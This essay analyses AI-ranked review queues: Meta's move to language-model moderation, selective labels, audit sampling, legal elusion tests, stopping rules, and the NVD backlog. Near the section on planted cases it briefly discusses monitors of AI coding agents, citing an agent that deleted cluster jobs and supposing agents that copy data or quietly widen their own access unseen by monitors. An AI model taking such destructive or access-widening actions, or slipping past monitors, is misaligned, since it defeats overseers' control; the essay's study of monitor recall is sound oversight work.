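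In December 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company would move to newer models over "the next few years" and use less human review in areas that are easy to automate. Meta (2026) said in March that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied moderators.

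Meta attached conditions to this plan. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), each model must consistently outperform the existing system in all of Meta's tests before it takes over. Meta also compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and monitors its accuracy after it takes over. People still make the final decision on appeals against account bans and make any required reports to law enforcement. Meta gives these as examples of high-risk decisions, but doesn't list ordinary appeals from users whose reports didn't lead to a takedown.

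The change seems to have been fast. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars annually. A Chinese summary of the same report, Xiao Yu's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the one-half figure to people familiar with the matter, so it isn't official. Xiao dates the replacement to 2026, while The Decoder gives 2025.

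If the figure is right, a language model now decides about half of the cases that Meta would once have sent to a person, including some in which it takes the post down. Removal from human review is then no longer an exception for obviously harmless posts. The reports don't give the proportion of these cases in which the model left a post up, which would be the most relevant number for judging how many harmful posts it misses.

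### Meta's figures and its employees' objections

Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, on average, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. Harrison Dupré reproduces the statement.

These figures are relative, so they don't show how many violations the models miss. If people catch 70 of 100 harmful posts in a test, models that find 10% more catch 77 and miss 23. If people catch only 40, the models catch 44 and miss 56. Either result would justify preferring the models to reviewers, but the second would be a poor reason to close reports without further checks.

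Meta's case is strongest for reports that no person would have read. Reports that expire unread catch no violations, so even a mediocre model that checks every report is an improvement. Users whose reports used to expire may well be better off now, but that depends on how the models perform on low-ranked reports, and Meta hasn't published those results separately.

Meta employees object mostly to wrong takedowns. One told the Financial Times that the models still take down harmless posts or quietly hide them, and that such a fast rollout needs more oversight. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also reports an internal complaint that the company lacks good enough measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism and denies that it is automating to save money.

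Workers also told the Guardian that the models struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that people have few ways to appeal (interviews summarised in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)). Meta replies that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the earlier ones covered about 80 languages, but a model can cover a language without being accurate in it. The 13% improvement is also an average, so the models could still do worse than people in some languages.

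The same summary cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase is consistent with what the employees described, but the group may also have heard about more takedowns because it became better known, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules.

Both sides could be right, because the models may make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining mistakes are harder to correct. The journalist with the bullseye over her face had got her case reviewed through someone at Meta, but one employee told the Guardian that even people who know someone there now find it very difficult to reach anyone who can help.

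### Five routes from ranking to removal

Meta's record suggests five ways a ranking can turn into removal when reviewers are short of time, some better documented than others.

| Route | Confirmed by Meta or its Board | Still an inference or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases expire | Software closed reports that nobody had reviewed within 48 hours | The number of reports, and whether the rule still applies |
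| An emergency measure stays | Software closed an appeal under the pandemic rules in May 2023 | What the software closes under its changed configuration |
| Saved time becomes staff cuts | Models take posts out of queues, and Meta plans to use fewer outside moderators | That Meta cut the hours the models had saved |
| Thresholds follow staffing | The pandemic rules were meant to reduce the number of reports that reached reviewers | That Meta has moved score thresholds for this reason |
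| Only flagged cases count in the figures | One published measure covers only takedowns, but another covers posts nobody flagged | That Meta doesn't know how often it closes valid reports |

Expiry is the best-documented route and needs no change to the AI at all, because the cutoff moves with the workload.

In 2020, closing low-priority reports was easy to defend because the alternative was to leave the whole queue to a fraction of the usual staff. Emergency measures like this can stay in place because ending them would mean finding reviewers for all the cases they close. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced 10,000 more cuts the following March. Outside contractors did much of its moderation, so it isn't clear how much the cuts affected review. Meta's reply to the Board shows that a company can also make an emergency measure part of its ordinary system by changing the settings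 and the message to users.

EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) argues that the same thing happened across the industry. EFF, a digital rights group, warned in 2020 that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it, and it now regards automated moderation as a permanent feature of online platforms. The article focuses mainly on wrongful takedowns, so it supports the claim of permanence better than any claim about unread reports.

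By contrast, several of Reddit's volunteer moderators aim to deal with every report, whatever the order. But each of them looks after particular forums, so their answers don't show that a company could do the same for billions of posts.

Time saved in review may have led to staff cuts at Meta, but the link is hard to prove. In 2025 the company wrote that removing harmless posts from the queues let reviewers concentrate on posts more likely to break its rules. In 2026 it announced that it would use fewer outside moderators. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage in which employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Nobody has published figures showing that the saved hours led to the cuts, and Meta may have had other reasons for them.

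How a company uses the saved time makes a large difference to lower-ranked cases. Suppose reviewers read the top 2,000 of 10,000 reports, and a language model screens out 1,000 of those 2,000 as harmless. If the company keeps all its reviewers, they can now read down to number 3,000. If it halves the team, they still stop at number 2,000, so they reach no more of the lower-ranked reports, and 1,000 reports that a person used to read now depend on the model alone. The company might describe the model's role the same way in both cases.

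Meta raised its takedown thresholds in 2025, but it said the purpose was to make fewer mistakes, and its reports don't link the change to staffing. The pandemic rules are more closely tied to staffing, because their purpose was to send fewer reports to reviewers. A score threshold could serve the same purpose. In the running example, the AI flags 1,080 cases a day. A manager whose team can read only 500 could raise the threshold until the AI flags 500. The team would then finish its list every day, and the other 580 cases would look like cases the AI had cleared.

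#### What Meta's latest report measures

Meta measures more than flagged cases. Its latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026 and includes two main measures. Precision is the share of takedowns that were correct, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so it leaves out every post that stayed up. Prevalence is the share of views that go to posts that break Meta's rules. Facebook (2019) explained that it chose prevalence partly because posts that nobody detects or reports can expose people to more harmful material than slow takedowns do.

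Prevalence is therefore a check on misses. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models. Prevalence in the other categories mostly stayed level. If the models had been clearing large numbers of widely seen harmful posts, these figures should have shown it.

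Comparisons over time are less certain because the figures depend on how a sample of posts is labelled. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an apparent increase that the company attributed to the labelling. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence in later reports. Some of the fall in nudity on Facebook might therefore come from the new method. If the models that label the sample resemble the models that moderate the posts, they may miss the same violations.

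Prevalence is measured across all views, so it also can't show what happened to the reports that software closed. The report's overview doesn't give how many there were or what share concerned real violations. Prevalence also gives little weight to posts that few people see, which Meta's ranking tends to place low too. A violent video with a million views counts as much as 25,000 posts that each show someone's home address and get 40 views.

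## Measuring what the removed cases contained

To find out what was in the reports that Meta's software closed, people would have to read a random sample of them. Without such a sample, an organisation's own records make its AI look better than it is.

In the running example, reviewers open the 1,080 flagged cases and find 90 harmful ones. These are the only harmful cases in the records, so recall calculated from the records is 100%. True recall is 90%, because the AI missed 10 harmful cases. The records would be identical if it had missed 90.

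### Labels that depend on an earlier decision

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. A label is the known outcome of a case, and an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2017. Their main example, explained in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. A defendant whom the judge detains cannot miss the court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar gap in child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as foster care placement, only in cases they chose to investigate.

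Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. If only patients with a positive result get the definitive test, a study will overstate the first test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall). For example, men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test result is above a threshold, so doctors know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had a verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

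Statisticians can sometimes correct the bias without more testing. One approach gives extra weight to verified patients of a kind that doctors seldom verify. It assumes that verified and unverified patients with the same recorded details are otherwise alike. Arifin and Yusof (2025) try to improve this approach in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives, as is normal in a review queue.

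A fixed threshold makes it even harder to correct for missing outcomes. Judges differ, so some release defendants whom others would detain, and the outcomes for those released provide some evidence about similar defendants who were detained. Software that removes every case scoring below 20 leaves no labelled cases in that range, so there are none to weight more heavily to make up for those removed.

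The gap also affects the next version of the AI. If developers retrain it on the 1,080 cases that reviewers opened, the training data will contain no posts like the home address under a jokey caption. Retraining is worse if the software records closed cases as harmless, because the new version then learns to treat such posts as harmless.

Ranking with full review avoids all this without extra work. Reviewers who open all 10,000 cases also open the day's ten misses, and each one they recognise provides a label that corrects a low score. If reviewers stop at a cutoff, only the cases above it get labels.

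### Drawing an audit sample

An organisation that removes cases can recover some of the missing labels with an audit sample. One of the most detailed public procedures comes from a US lawsuit. Each side in such a case must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests, and there may be millions to search. Lawyers often have software rank the documents, read down the list, and leave the rest unread. United States District Court, N.D. Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) sets out how the parties had to check what they had missed. Its main steps, adapted to a review queue, are these:

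1. *Define the removed group.* Include every case that left the process without a person's judgement, including those that earlier filters dropped.
2. *Draw at random.* Every removed case needs a known chance of selection. The court required 2,000 documents from the pile that the software had excluded, 500 that reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant.
3. *Hide the AI's score.* An expert read the 3,000 documents in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or what anyone had decided about it.
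4. *Estimate the misses, with an interval.* Scale up the number found to the size of the removed group, and report the range of values that the sample can't rule out.
5. *Decide in advance what result suspends removal.* In the lawsuit, review had to continue if the sample suggested that many important documents remained.

Organisations can easily define the removed group too narrowly. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises people in the legal field who want to test the ranking software but not the keyword search that comes before it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* calculates that if the search finds 50% of relevant documents and the software finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%. The court's procedure doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the collection was complete when the ranking began.

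Besides hiding the scores, mixing the groups counters the prevalence effect by giving auditors more harmful cases to find. It also shows how many harmful cases the ordinary reviewers overlooked.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads 300 of the day's 8,920 removed cases. If K of the N removed cases are harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is approximately

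(1 − n/N)^K.

With K = 10, the auditor has about a 71% chance of finding nothing, even though the AI is missing ten harmful cases a day.

By the one-in-twenty standard used earlier for perfect test scores, the highest miss rate r that such a result can't rule out solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, and r is close to 3/n. The last column assumes that the AI still catches 90 harmful cases a day.

| Cases read, none harmful | Highest rate not ruled out | Misses a day | Recall could be as low as |
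|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 89 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 99% |

A sample of 300 removed cases can contain no harmful ones even if the AI misses half of all harmful cases. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of removed cases are harmful takes a sample of about 3,000 with no harmful ones. Reading 3,000 posts at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, which a large platform can manage, but reading 3,000 security alerts at 15 minutes each takes 750 hours.

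Real security queues are even harder to audit. If one unflagged alert in 90,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, an audit would need to check around 270,000 alerts and find no harmful ones to show that the rate was no higher than that. Random sampling alone would require too much review to be practical.

An organisation can build up its sample over time. If auditors read 300 removed posts a day for ten days, they will typically find about three harmful ones in 3,000. They would then estimate nine misses a day, but the 95% interval runs from about two to 26, so recall could be from 78% to 98%. Pooling the days also assumes that the miss rate stayed level. If a new kind of abuse appeared on the ninth day, including the eight earlier days would make it harder to detect.

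Auditors miss cases too. If they recognise only 70% of the harmful posts they read, finding three suggests that the AI misses about 13 a day instead of nine.

The rule for suspending removal has to allow for chance. Suppose the organisation suspends removal whenever auditors find eight or more harmful cases in 3,000. With ten misses a day, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of ten-day periods. If the misses tripled to 30 a day, the rule would trigger a suspension within one period about four times in five. A lower limit would catch more increases but cause more false alarms. A single very serious case, such as a credible death threat, may justify suspension whatever the count. The court likewise considered the importance of the missed documents alongside its recall estimate.

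Choosing the limit beforehand matters because, once the result is known, someone can always dismiss eight finds as bad luck. Vara and Vercel both set limits in advance, but not for a sample of the cases their software had cleared.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

If most misses score just below the threshold, auditors will find more of them by reading more cases there. They must then reweight the results by counting each harmful case as the number of removed cases it represents, which is the size of its score group divided by the number of cases auditors read from that group.

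Over ten days, the AI in the running example removes 89,200 cases, 100 of them harmful. Suppose 70 of the harmful cases are among the 9,200 just below the threshold, and the other 30 are among the remaining 80,000. Auditors read 1,500 cases from each group.

| | Near the threshold | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| Removed cases | 9,200 | 80,000 |
| Cases read | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful cases found | 11 | 1 |
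| Each find counts as | 6.1 | 53.3 |
| Estimated misses | 67 | 53 |

The total is about 120 misses, or 12 a day, close to the true figure of ten. Without the weights, the 12 misses found in 3,000 cases would give an estimate of 36 a day.

This sample modestly reduces the typical error of the estimate, from about 5.5 misses a day with a simple random sample to about 4.5. If auditors read 2,700 cases near the threshold and only 300 from the larger, lower-scoring group, the error rises to about nine, because a single find in the larger group would then count as 267 misses. That group includes the post with the home address, which scored 3 out of 100. An audit concentrated near the threshold mostly finds harmful cases that scored just below it, and can overlook harm that the AI doesn't detect at all.

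### What lawyers learned from the elusion test

Lawyers have sampled their discarded piles for years. In what they call the elusion test, they read a random sample of the documents that nobody reviewed and calculate the share that is relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate the share to within two percentage points. In the running example, two percentage points of the removed pile would be 178 cases a day, more than all the harmful cases that arrive. (That margin is for the worst case, in which half of the pile is relevant. If the auditors found nothing in 2,399 cases, they could rule out a rate above about 0.13%.)

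A low share of relevant documents in the pile can also hide low recall, for the same reason that a high negative predictive value can. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) therefore insists on estimating the number of missed items as well as their share of the pile.

A more serious weakness of the elusion test is that it can overstate the share of relevant documents a search has found. The law firm Redgrave demonstrated this in June 2026, in a study Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 people used ranking software to search 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. According to the elusion test, the team had found 100% of the relevant documents, but the figure was 64% when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection.

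Both results were correct. The sample from the discarded pile contained nothing relevant, because the missing documents had already gone to reviewers, who marked them irrelevant. The software then trained on those mistakes. An audit of removed cases alone has the same blind spot. If reviewers in the running example recognise only 72 of the 90 harmful cases that the AI flags, such an audit would put recall at 72 out of 82, or 88%. The system as a whole catches 72%. The procedure in the chicken lawsuit avoids this error by calculating recall as

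found / (found + wrongly marked irrelevant + never reviewed),

with each number scaled up from its own sample.

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two methods in a real Irish lawsuit, with experienced barristers as reviewers. The elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five of six searches and understated it by 14 in the sixth. The barristers who read the discarded sample had often done the original review, and they knew that the discarded documents weren't supposed to include anything relevant. When an independent reviewer read the same samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% for one search but rose from 67% to 93% for another. With so few relevant documents in a sample, one reader's judgement can change the estimate substantially.

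Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, who helped write the paper, developed a competitor to the software whose elusion test did badly, and Grossman also wrote the procedure used in the chicken lawsuit. Redgrave's result, which comes from a separate source, supports the same criticism. At least one court has accepted that criticism. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a New Jersey judge ordered the company Express Scripts to sample its full set of documents, including those it wanted to exclude because they had gone through quality control.

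Even the expert in Redgrave's study was an imperfect standard. He marked 73 of 1,000 documents relevant without seeing the AI's opinion. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed ten of them to relevant, so by his own later judgement he had missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Cameron points out that the AI may have corrected him or merely persuaded him. Auditors can benefit from seeing the AI's reasoning, but they should record their own decision first, and a second person should settle any disagreement.

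### When reviewers may abandon a ranked list

Researchers who write systematic reviews have a similar problem, because they try to find every study on a question, which can mean reading thousands of abstracts. Software ranks the abstracts, and the researchers want to know when they can safely stop reading. A stopping rule is a method for choosing that point.

One common rule is to stop reading after a fixed number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. In tests by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, stopping after 50 saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target of 95% recall 39% of the time. The rule would be useless in the running example, because 50 removed cases drawn at random contain nothing harmful about 95% of the time.

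Under another rule, readers estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample at the start and stop when they have found 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated what happens with 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. Readers stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that they never reach 95% of it and read everything.

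Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical test instead. Readers work down the ranking until relevant items become rare, then draw items at random from the unread pile. After each draw, they calculate the probability of finding so few relevant items if recall were still below the target. They stop when that probability drops below 5%.

In the running example, reviewers have found 90 harmful cases. Recall is below 95% if at least five more remain, so the test has to rule out five. If reviewers found nothing, they could stop after these numbers of random draws from the 8,920 unread cases:

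| Recall target | Remaining cases to rule out | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 39 | About 660 |
| 90% | 11 | About 2,100 |
| 95% | 5 | About 4,000 |

Since ten harmful cases remain, reviewers aiming for 95% would probably find some of them and have to keep reading. In the tests, this method reached its target more than 95% of the time but saved only 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the ranked items as if they were a random sample saved 17%.

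*Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of documents that people had already screened in full. Only the test by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen never stopped before reaching its target. (Müller-Hansen is also an author of the comparison.) The test was cautious, so after reaching a 95% target, readers screened an average of 34% of the remaining documents before stopping. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant documents gave an average recall of 34%. A method based on the AI's own scores and their variance usually worked, but in about 4% of cases it missed up to half of the relevant documents.

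Many rules failed because the rankings had plateaus. Readers would find nothing for a while and then reach a new cluster of relevant documents, which the software had ranked low until it had an example. A moderation queue could easily have the same pattern, with a long run of harmless posts followed by a type of abuse that the AI hasn't learned to detect.

These results may not carry over to rarer harms. Repke and colleagues excluded collections in which fewer than about 1% of documents were relevant, and the average share was 5%. A systematic review also has a fixed list of documents, while a queue gets new cases every day, so passing the test on one day's posts doesn't show that the system would pass on the next day's.

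Still, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful standard for judging a cutoff. Callaghan and colleagues want every rule to have a recall target and a stated level of confidence, and not to depend on settings that a user could choose well only by already knowing the answer, such as how many irrelevant items in a row are enough. A manager who stops at item 2,000 because the shift ends meets none of these conditions. They accept that some teams will stop for lack of money or time, but ask those teams to estimate what they may have missed. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the cost of further reading against its value for the final decision.

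### Planted cases, complaints and incidents

Random audits take a lot of work when harm is rare. In the running example, an auditor reads 892 removed cases on average to find one miss. An organisation may therefore also plant test cases. Staff insert known harmful cases into the stream and count how many the AI removes from review, so every planted case shows how the AI handles a harmful case.

Repke and colleagues tested a version of this method that hides documents already known to be relevant and stops once readers have found enough of them. It nearly always reached its target but often continued for much longer than necessary. An 80% target required 15 known documents, and finding those at random would have meant reading about 300 documents on average and up to 1,800 in some collections.

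The known documents in that test came from the collection itself. Planted attacks and abusive posts are usually invented, so they cover only what staff think of. If nobody thought to plant a home address under a jokey caption, a perfect score on the planted posts doesn't show whether the AI would handle one correctly. Real cases from past audits make better tests, provided developers haven't trained the AI on them. A good way to check the auditors is to mix planted cases into the audit sample and count how many they recognise.

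User appeals are easy to collect, and each successful one proves that the system made a mistake. But the people harmed by a post the system missed may not know about it, and the number of appeals also depends on how easy they are to file. A drop in appeals can therefore mean that the system missed fewer posts or that the form became harder to fill in.

Incidents are more convincing evidence, but they come late and mostly reveal harm that people can see. Anthropic's staff noticed the deleted cluster jobs, but they might not have noticed if the agent had copied data instead. An organisation should trace every incident back to the decision that let it through, but it can't treat a year with few incidents as evidence of a low miss rate.

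An organisation can make a more direct comparison by checking whether its AI also flagged the cases that people reported independently. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had reported. A monitor that missed those sessions would clearly be inadequate, so this check is a useful minimum.

The result is weak evidence about harm that nobody noticed. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, and ten of these are so obvious that employees report them. A monitor that flags those ten and half of the other 90 catches 55 sessions. Its recall is 100% on the sessions employees reported, but 55% overall. Employees' reports would give a fair estimate of overall recall only if the sessions they notice were no easier for the monitor to catch than the rest. That is unlikely, because a deleted folder or an angry colleague draws people's attention and also leaves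 plain evidence in the session record. Employees and the monitor might both miss an agent that quietly widened its own access. To estimate how often that happens, OpenAI would need people to read a random sample of the sessions its monitor did not flag.

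## Watching for unplanned removal and choosing what gives way under overload

An audit sample estimates how much harm the unread cases contain, but somebody first has to notice that cases are going unread. If nobody chose the cutoff, nobody will have announced it. Four figures reveal such a cutoff, and most queue software already records the data needed to calculate them.

- *Share opened by a person, by score band.* Group one week's arrivals by score and count how many in each group a person opened. If the share falls from nearly 100% in one band to nearly zero in the next, the cutoff lies between them.
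- *Age of the oldest unreviewed case.* If this keeps rising, reviewers are falling behind or skipping part of the queue.
- *Closures without human review.* Count every case that software closed, approved or let expire, and record the reason.
- *Arrivals against review capacity.* Compare them over several weeks, and count only the hours that reviewers actually spend on review.

Any of these can mislead on its own. Under a rule like Meta's, which closed unread reports after 48 hours, the oldest open report is never more than two days old, so only the count of closures shows the problem. The overall share of cases opened can't replace the share in each band, because a team that reads the top half of its list and a team that reads every second case both open 50%.

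Engineers who run queues of computer messages use similar alarms. AWS's *New Amazon CloudWatch metric for Amazon SQS* (2016) introduced a measure of the oldest message's age, so that developers could add processing capacity when messages had waited too long. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists failing to measure that age as a common mistake. Adding reviewers takes far longer than adding computers, so the alarm on a human queue has to go off earlier.

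### The average that stays healthy

Managers may prefer to watch the average wait for flagged cases, because those are the most likely to be harmful. Suppose the team in the running example works around the clock, reads flagged cases first and takes the rest oldest first. Once more cases arrive than the team can handle, every reviewer is always busy. The earlier queueing formula then gives an average wait of 1/(C − 1,080) of a day for a flagged case, where C is the daily capacity.

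| Capacity per day | Average wait, flagged cases | Unflagged cases opened, as a share of arrivals | Oldest unread case after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | Under 10 seconds | 100% | Minutes old |
| 5,000 | 22 seconds | 44% | 17 days old |
| 2,000 | 94 seconds | 10% | 27 days old |
| 1,200 | 12 minutes | 1.3% | Nearly 30 days old |

A manager with a target average wait of one hour would meet it in every row. The average wait reaches an hour only when capacity falls to about 1,104 cases a day, and at that capacity reviewers open 24 of the day's 8,920 unflagged cases.

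### A backlog that nobody planned

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government list of known flaws in software and hardware, fell behind in this way even though no AI ranked its entries. New entries appear automatically within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score and the affected products, which security teams use to decide what to fix. An entry without this analysis is still public, so it isn't a miss in the usual sense, but users have to do the analysis themselves or buy it elsewhere.

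The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when the analysts' contract lapsed. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 entries were waiting at the start of June. The inspectors calculated that NIST needed to process about 6,200 entries a month, but even a fully trained team with no other duties could have processed only about 5,300. The team never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and by the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

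Comparing arrivals with capacity would have shown at the outset that NIST couldn't keep its promise. Outsiders couldn't easily make that comparison, because the public dashboard showed inaccurate figures for two status categories from at least March to July 2025.

Analysts were supposed to handle the most critical entries first, including flaws that attackers were already exploiting, but NIST set no deadline for them. Of 226 such entries, 34% took longer than one weekday, a limit the inspectors chose themselves. Without a deadline from NIST, these delays broke none of its rules, and nobody had a reason to flag them.

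NIST accepted all six of the inspectors' recommendations. Its lawyers objected that the evaluation left out some of the agency's legal duties, and said the backlog coincided with a surge of entries linked to the rise of AI. The surge helps explain why the backlog kept growing, but not why work almost stopped in February 2024.

### Five things that can give way

When more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, an organisation can add reviewers, slow the inflow, hold cases until someone reviews them, let waits grow, or remove some cases openly. It makes sense to consider these options in that order, because the first two can keep every case under timely human review, while the last leaves some cases without it.

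| | Reported posts | Security alerts | Pull requests | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | Yes, after training | Yes, but expensive | Yes, if they know the code | Rarely, since the user knows the task best |
| Slow the inflow | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Hold until reviewed | For some posts | By isolating a computer | Usual default | Usual default |
| Let waits grow | Harm continues | Attack continues | Work is late | Task stalls |
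| Remove openly | Yes | Yes | Yes, by approving or rejecting | Yes, by allowing or blocking |

*Adding reviewers* is one option. The team in the running example can review only 5,000 of the 10,000 cases that arrive each day. Reviewing the other 5,000 would take about five extra eight-hour shifts a day at 30 seconds per post, or 156 at 15 minutes per security alert. New reviewers also need training. NIST's new analysts weren't all fully trained until November 2024, six months after the contract began. Hiring enough reviewers to keep up with arrivals only stops the backlog from growing. If the team falls 5,000 cases behind every day for 30 days and then expands to handle 11,000 a day, it needs another 150 days to catch up.

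An organisation can slow the inflow of cases, most easily where it controls whoever creates them. If 20 engineers with coding agents each open ten pull requests a day and their colleagues can review 80, a daily limit of four each matches submissions to review capacity. A user who can properly judge 30 permission prompts an hour can keep up with two agents that each produce 15. Slowing the inflow also slows the work, including a lot of harmless work.

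Limits on outsiders are less reliable. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, allows each author two new submissions a month, but the total can still grow if more people submit. Another approach is to ask for evidence with each submission. The blogger windshock argues in *The AI Slop Paradox* that AI lets people produce in minutes a vulnerability report that a security team may need hours or days to check. Requiring a working demonstration would shift some of the work to the sender, but it would also deter some people who had found a real flaw.

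A platform can limit how often new accounts post, but limiting how often users can report posts would cut off warnings and leave harmful posts online. Security teams have even less control over incoming cases, because attackers decide how often to attack. A team can switch off a noisy detection rule, but that removes cases before they enter the queue, so the team should count it as removal.

An overloaded system can hold cases until someone reviews them. Pull requests and agent actions usually wait for review anyway. But if a platform that gets 10,000 posts a day and can review only 5,000 hid each post until a moderator had read it, the number of hidden posts would grow by 5,000 a day, and nearly all of them would be harmless. Holding only new members' posts would hide fewer harmless ones. Pressure to release held cases can also lead reviewers to approve them without reading them, as many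 users do with permission prompts.

*Letting waits grow* works for a short surge. If a team that can handle 12,000 cases a day gets 15,000 a day for three days, it builds a backlog of 9,000. When arrivals return to 10,000 a day, it catches up in four and a half days. If arrivals stay above capacity, the backlog keeps growing and some cases are never reviewed, so they are in effect removed without anyone having decided to remove them.

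One option is to remove some cases openly. For posts and alerts, this means accepting that some harm will continue. Unread pull requests and agent actions can be either let through or refused, and refusing is safer where a mistake would be hard to undo. Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

### Who gets the remaining places

An organisation that can't read every case still has to decide which unflagged cases to read. If reviewers can read 5,000 cases, they read all 1,080 flagged ones and have room for 3,920 of the other 8,920. If they choose those at random, each unflagged case has a 44% chance of being read. If they follow the scores strictly, they never read the 5,000 lowest-ranked cases. If reviewers can read only 1,200 cases, they have room for just 120 unflagged ones, and the chance under random selection falls to 1.3%.

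How many harmful cases each rule catches depends on how good the scores are below the threshold. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that seven of the day's ten unflagged harmful cases are among the 920 just below the threshold and three are among the other 8,000, spread randomly within each group. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every harmful case they open.

| Rule for the remaining places | Caught at 5,000 (of 10) | Caught at 1,200 (of 10) | Chance for the lowest-ranked case |
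|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4 | 0.1 | 44%, or 1.3% at 1,200 |
| Strict score order | 8.1 | 0.9 | None |
| Three-quarters by score, a quarter random | 8.1 | 0.7 | 16%, or 0.3% at 1,200 |

At a capacity of 5,000, the mixed rule catches as many harmful cases as strict score order, because in this example the scores don't predict harm among the bottom 8,000. A random case from that group is as likely to be harmful as the next one on the list. If the scores do predict harm that far down, the mixed rule catches somewhat fewer. The post with the home address, at number 9,400, goes from no chance of being reviewed to about one in six. The randomly chosen cases also serve as an audit sample, which strict score order never provides.

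At a capacity of 1,200, random places find fewer harmful cases than the same places would if used just below the threshold. The mixed rule misses about a fifth of the unflagged harmful cases that strict order would have caught. When capacity falls below 1,080, each random place replaces a flagged case. Fifty random reviews a day would then leave about four harmful flagged cases unread and find one unflagged harmful case every 18 days. An organisation might still want a small random sample, but it should know how many harmful cases it would miss as a result.

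Norris, Bhatt and Wu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Cyber Risk Triage*, propose a different mixture for deciding which software flaws to fix first. Analysts take the cases with middling scores, where the automated recommendations proved unstable, and software handles the clear ones. In the running example, this would send reviewers to the cases just below the threshold, where most of the misses are. It would not catch the home address, which the AI scored wrongly with great confidence.

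Another mixed rule raises a case's priority the longer it waits. If a post gains ten points a day, one that first scored 3 will, after five days, rank level with a new post that scores 53. Like the maximum wait in radiology, this rule needs spare capacity.

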